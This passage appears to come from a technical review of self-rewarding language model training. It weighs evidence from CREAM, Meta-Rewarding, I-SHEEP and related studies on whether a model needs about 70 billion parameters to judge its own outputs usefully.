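With implicit rewards, Llama 3 8B's score changed by less than a point in each of the first two rounds of CREAM's plain loop, which could easily be chance. The model did slightly better when Wang and colleagues weakened the training by multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25. It then scored 81.29% after the first round and 81.32% after the second, so the training settings may partly explain the small second-round drop in score without this change.

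With a judge prompt, the same model got worse from the first round, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their view that small models can't judge this way. But *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* ran a prompted loop on a model of the same size and generation, and its win rate rose by 10 points:

| | CREAM's prompted run | Plain loop in *Meta-Rewarding* |
|---|---|---|
| Training requests | Mostly questions from the five tests' training sets | Open-ended requests written by Llama 2-Chat |
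| Answers to each request | 5 | 7 |
| Judgements averaged | Not stated | 11 |
| Judging examples beforehand | None described | 1,630 |
| Length control | None described | Yes |
| Outside test | Exact answers to set questions | GPT-4 Turbo's preference between chat answers |
| Change over the run | −3.1 points in two rounds | +10.0 points in four rounds |

The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. The original judge prompt gives no points specifically for choosing the right option, so training on its scores can easily improve a model's chat answers while making it worse at multiple-choice questions. That happened in the original 70-billion-parameter run, where the AlpacaEval win rate doubled but the ARC-Easy score fell by 5.8 points. CREAM's prompted 8-billion-parameter model had a smaller drop on ARC-Easy, of 3.0 points.

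In CREAM's prompted run, the GSM8K arithmetic score rose from 78.39% to 78.99% over the two rounds, while scores on the four multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 6 points. CREAM's own remedy, softening the labels, prevented most of the decline and left the prompted model at 80.59%, slightly above its starting score.

The successful run gained less on other tests. On Arena-Hard, the model rose from 24.2% to 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. On MT-Bench, its first replies did not improve and its follow-up replies got worse, typically by more than 0.2 points out of ten. The run still counts as a success, but its 10-point gain came on the test most similar to its training requests.

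It is unclear how much the judging examples or the repeated judgements mattered, because the two runs differed in too many other ways. Running CREAM's prompted loop on open-ended requests, or evaluating the *Meta-Rewarding* model on the five tests, would help clarify this.

### How a weak judge can still help

The judge in the successful 8-billion-parameter run was surprisingly poor. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had GPT-4 Turbo pick the better answer from pairs written by the untuned model. It showed each pair in both orders and kept the 170 pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's choice stayed the same. The judge, averaging 11 scores for each answer, agreed with those choices on 51% to 57% of the pairs. With so few pairs, random variation can move the agreement rate by about 7 points either way, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

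The loop doesn't train on random pairs, though. Agreement was usually higher when the student picked its own best and worst of seven answers:

| Plain loop, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pairs GPT-4 chose | Pairs the student chose | Pairs the student chose, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| After judging examples | 51.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| Round 2 | 52.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
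| Round 3 | 55.7% | 61.1% | 72.7% |
| Round 4 | 53.0% | 64.4% | 78.4% |

(Ties count as half an agreement in the first two columns. About half of the student's chosen pairs were ties, probably because GPT-4 changed its choice when the order changed.)

Even a poor judge labels pairs more accurately when each pair consists of the responses it scored highest and lowest. In the simple model of noisy scoring used earlier to study averaging, a judge that orders 55% of random pairs correctly would order its own best and worst of seven responses correctly about 62% of the time. If the remaining mistakes are random, a round of 5,000 such pairs would push the language model in the right direction about as strongly as 1,200 perfectly labelled pairs.

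This also fits the failure on Mistral 7B, whose judge was right on about 50% of the pairs in an outside test, which is about what guessing would achieve. If a judge is guessing, its highest and lowest scores are no more reliable than the rest, and more pairs wouldn't help.

Agreement with GPT-4 Turbo matters more here than elsewhere because AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge built from the same model. A student model whose answers fit GPT-4's preferences will score well on that test even where people's preferences differ.

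### Mathematics at 7 and 72 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment on the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. They trained each model on about 29,000 worked solutions and 4,000 judging examples, then ran three rounds in which the model scored its own outputs.

The plain loop did little at either size. Over the three rounds, the small model's average score across six tests rose by 1.2 points and the large model's fell by 1.3. That difference comes mostly from two small tests, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, where one more correct answer raises the test score by 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Across the other four tests, the small model went from 64.1% to 65.0% and the large one from 69.6% to 69.8%.

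The difficulty seems to come from the task itself. It is hard to write a scheme that gives long mathematical solutions sensible marks out of five, because one wrong line can ruin an otherwise clear answer. Even GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.32 when it scored whole solutions, but it was 0.88 when it compared two versions of a single step.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had the student judge one step at a time:

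1. The student writes six possible next steps for a partly solved problem.
2. It compares the steps in pairs, using a judge prompt that asks for an explanation and a winner.
3. The step with the most wins becomes the preferred answer and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected answer. If they have the same number of wins, the student goes back a step and tries again.
4. The solution continues from the preferred step, and the process repeats until the problem is finished.
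5. DPO trains the student on all the pairs of steps.

This raised the average by 4.4 points for the small model and 4.7 for the large one. Without the two very small tests, the gains were about 2.6 and 1.3 points. The small model benefited at least as much as the large one, though it had more room to improve.

In judging, seed training made up for most of the difference in model size. With three examples in the prompt and no training, the base models picked the better step 57.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 73.4% at 72 billion. After seed training, they were right 92.8% and 95.6% of the time, which reduced the gap from about 16 points to about 3. Accuracy stayed within about a point of those figures in later rounds.

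OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgements in the small model's seed data, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that agreed with a reward model they had built from Qwen2.5 72B. The test examples came from the same process, so the 92.8% measures how well the small model learned to imitate o1 and the reward model.

### How the advantage of checking grows with scale

A model can learn from its own scores only if the answers it approves are better than the ones it usually writes. Song and colleagues measured this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers, and $f_{\text{kept}}$ means the same model with only its approved answers kept, then

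$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f_{\text{kept}})-J(f)$$

Suppose a model gets 50% of its answers right, and 56% of the answers it approves are right. The gap is 6 points. The relative gap is those 6 points divided by the 50 points of improvement still possible, or 12%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then take the average. This measure is fairer to strong models because they have few mistakes left to find, and those are usually subtle.

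They had base models write 128 answers to each question and score every answer from 1 to 10 after some reasoning. These are results on GSM8K, keeping answers that scored at least 8:

| Base model | Answers correct | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
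| Qwen1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 2.1 | 6.2% |

Within each model family, the relative gap grows with model size. Song and colleagues relate it to pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train the base model, which depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They suggest that the relative gap rises by roughly the same amount each time compute doubles.

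Differences between generations are just as large. Qwen2 7B has a bigger relative gap than Llama 2 70B, and Qwen2 1.5B has a bigger one than Qwen1.5 32B. Compute is unlikely to explain the second case, because the smaller model would have needed about twenty times as much training text to match the larger model's compute. The reason may be that newer training data contains more mathematics.

In these figures, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 gain almost nothing from checking their own arithmetic, while the 70-billion-parameter version gains a lot. The belief that a model needs 70 billion parameters therefore looks quite reasonable for Llama 2, but that threshold would be far too high for Qwen2.

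The paper's text states the lower limit a little too firmly. It describes the gap as zero or negative for nearly all checking methods on Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B. In the full results, this is true only of Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the other two models mostly have small positive gaps.

Some tasks seem to require a very large model. Song and colleagues also tested four-by-four sudoku, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one. Only the models with 70 or 72 billion parameters clearly benefited from checking their own solutions. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles on average, and selecting the solutions it approved added 17.0 points, while Qwen2 7B and smaller versions gained nothing. They suggest that most models have seen mathematical solutions being checked during pretraining, but rarely sudoku solutions.

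Using a larger model didn't help with factual questions. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it in an answer, and on Natural Questions the gap was below 1 point for every model tested, including those with 70 billion parameters or more.

Two other findings make the self-rewarding loop harder to predict. When Song and colleagues used different models to write and to check, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it. In the loop, one model does both jobs, so a larger model judges better but also makes mistakes that are harder to find, which offsets part of the benefit. Most self-rewarding runs also start from instruction-tuned models, and the relationship between the gap and model size disappeared for the tuned versions of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, though it held for the three Llama 2-Chat models.

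### One family from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters

*I-SHEEP* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that size matters. The researchers used six sizes of the Qwen1.5 base model. In each round, the model wrote about 10,000 requests and answers, scored the answers, and dropped the low-scoring ones. The researchers then trained the base model to imitate the rest. This method is related to the self-rewarding loop but uses no preference pairs or DPO, so its findings about size may not carry over.

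The main outside test was IFEval, which has 541 prompts:

| Size | IFEval after first round | Best later round | Extra prompts passed | TriviaQA, base model | TriviaQA after third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.5% | 16.3% | 4 | 31.2% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 19.4% | 19.8% | 2 | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| 7B | 28.5% | 30.1% | 9 | 51.0% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 28.8% | 30.9% | 11 | 57.7% | 55.3% |
| 32B | 33.5% | 36.4% | 16 | 65.9% | 59.7% |
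| 72B | 35.7% | 44.6% | 48 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

Liang and colleagues report improvement at every size, but passing two or four more prompts out of 541 is no evidence of improvement. The gains at 7 and 14 billion parameters could also be due to chance. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved by a wide margin, and only it improved on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

Self-scoring contributed to that gain. Without it, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 37.5% on IFEval after three rounds, compared with about 42% when it scored its answers for both quality and how well they followed the request.

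But the method didn't work equally well on every large model. Llama 3 70B scored only 9.4% after the first round and 9.6% after the second, well below Qwen1.5 1.8B, then improved more in the third. Both began as base models, so even a 70-billion-parameter model can start in a state where the early rounds barely help.

Larger Qwen models also kept improving for longer. Performance on IFEval peaked in the second round for models up to 14 billion parameters, in the third at 32 billion and in the fifth at 72 billion. However, when Song and colleagues tested the same Qwen1.5 family on arithmetic, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion. They used a fixed set of questions, whereas the *I-SHEEP* models wrote new requests each round, so larger models may keep improving for longer partly because they can write better requests.

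Small models can also appear to learn more from their scores than they do. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more in the first round than selecting better answers could explain. They had mainly learned to write the final answer in the format the test required.

### Below 7 billion parameters, and newer models

All the DPO runs in the table use models with at least 7 billion parameters, but other kinds of training have used smaller models as their own judges. In *ACE-RL*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on its own scores. Its WritingBench score rose from 72.4 to 78.2 when it judged with overall scores, and to 81.8 when it checked separate requirements. The same model reached 79.7 when an 8-billion-parameter judge gave the overall scores, so doubling the judge's size added 1.5 points, less than the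 3.6 gained by checking separate requirements.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports results for a model as small as 1.5 billion parameters. Its method turns a single judgement into more detailed rewards within the answer. On four tests of medical, scientific and research questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did nearly as well when it served as its own judge as when the judge was Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 30B. A model this small may be a better judge than its size suggests, or the method may not need a very good judge. The result doesn't show that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could run the original loop, with its five-point scores and DPO pairs.

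In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), a stronger teacher model supplies one answer per request, and the small student model ranks its own answers using that answer as a reference point. The paper describes feedback that comes entirely from the student as often unstable and prone to drift. This method requires much less from the teacher than having it score every candidate, but the student no longer relies only on its own feedback.

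A newer model can also judge as well as a much larger older one, which makes a size requirement harder to define. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compared three possible judges for DPO training. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.0% on JudgeBench, while the older Qwen3-235B, with almost nine times as many parameters, averaged 77.5%. The two scored about the same on RewardBench 2 (76.5% and 76.1%).

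The newer model's higher scores may not be due to its generation alone, because it appears to use all 27 billion of its parameters for each word, while the 235-billion-parameter model uses only about 22 billion. The third judge, Qwen3.5-35B, is also newer than the 235-billion-parameter model but uses only about 3 billion parameters for each word. It scored 79.1% on JudgeBench and 65.5% on RewardBench 2. So a newer judge isn't always better, and the total parameter count in a model's name can be misleading. These models judged another model's answers, so the scores measure judging ability, not whether a self-rewarding loop would succeed.

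### Testing the claim that it takes about 70 billion parameters

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because two 8-billion-parameter models gained about as much from the prompted loop as the original 70-billion-parameter model did. What is left is the weaker claim that size helps, and to test it we need runs where little else changed:

| What mainly differed | Runs compared | Change from start to finish |
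|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 2 7B and 13B, implicit reward | −9.3 and −6.1 points |
| Size | Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B, whole solutions | +1.2 and −1.3 |
| Size | Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B, single steps | +4.4 and +4.7 |
| Generation | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | −9.3 and +0.5 |
| Earlier tuning | Llama 3 8B, base and tuned, implicit reward | +1.0 and +0.5 |
| Task and preparation | Llama 3 8B, judge prompt, in CREAM and *Meta-Rewarding* | −3.1 and +10.0 |

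Model size made less difference than the Llama generation or the task. The comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3 doesn't isolate the effect of generation, because Meta also tuned the two differently. Earlier tuning had little effect on the gain from the loop but a large effect on the final score, because the tuned model started 46 points ahead.

Each of the successful small models also learned to judge from a much larger model, which partly supports the claim. The two successful 8-billion-parameter models learned from Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o, and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model learned from o1. The original 70-billion-parameter model generated its own judging examples. An 8-billion-parameter model might be able to do the same, but none of these runs tested that.

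The table also has no runs between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so it can't be used to locate any threshold in that range. The most useful missing experiment would apply the original recipe, with the same requests and human rankings, to Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B and to Llama 3 8B and 70B. Each model would have to write its own judging examples. If Llama 3 8B then did as well as Llama 2 70B, the size requirement would have applied to only one generation of models.
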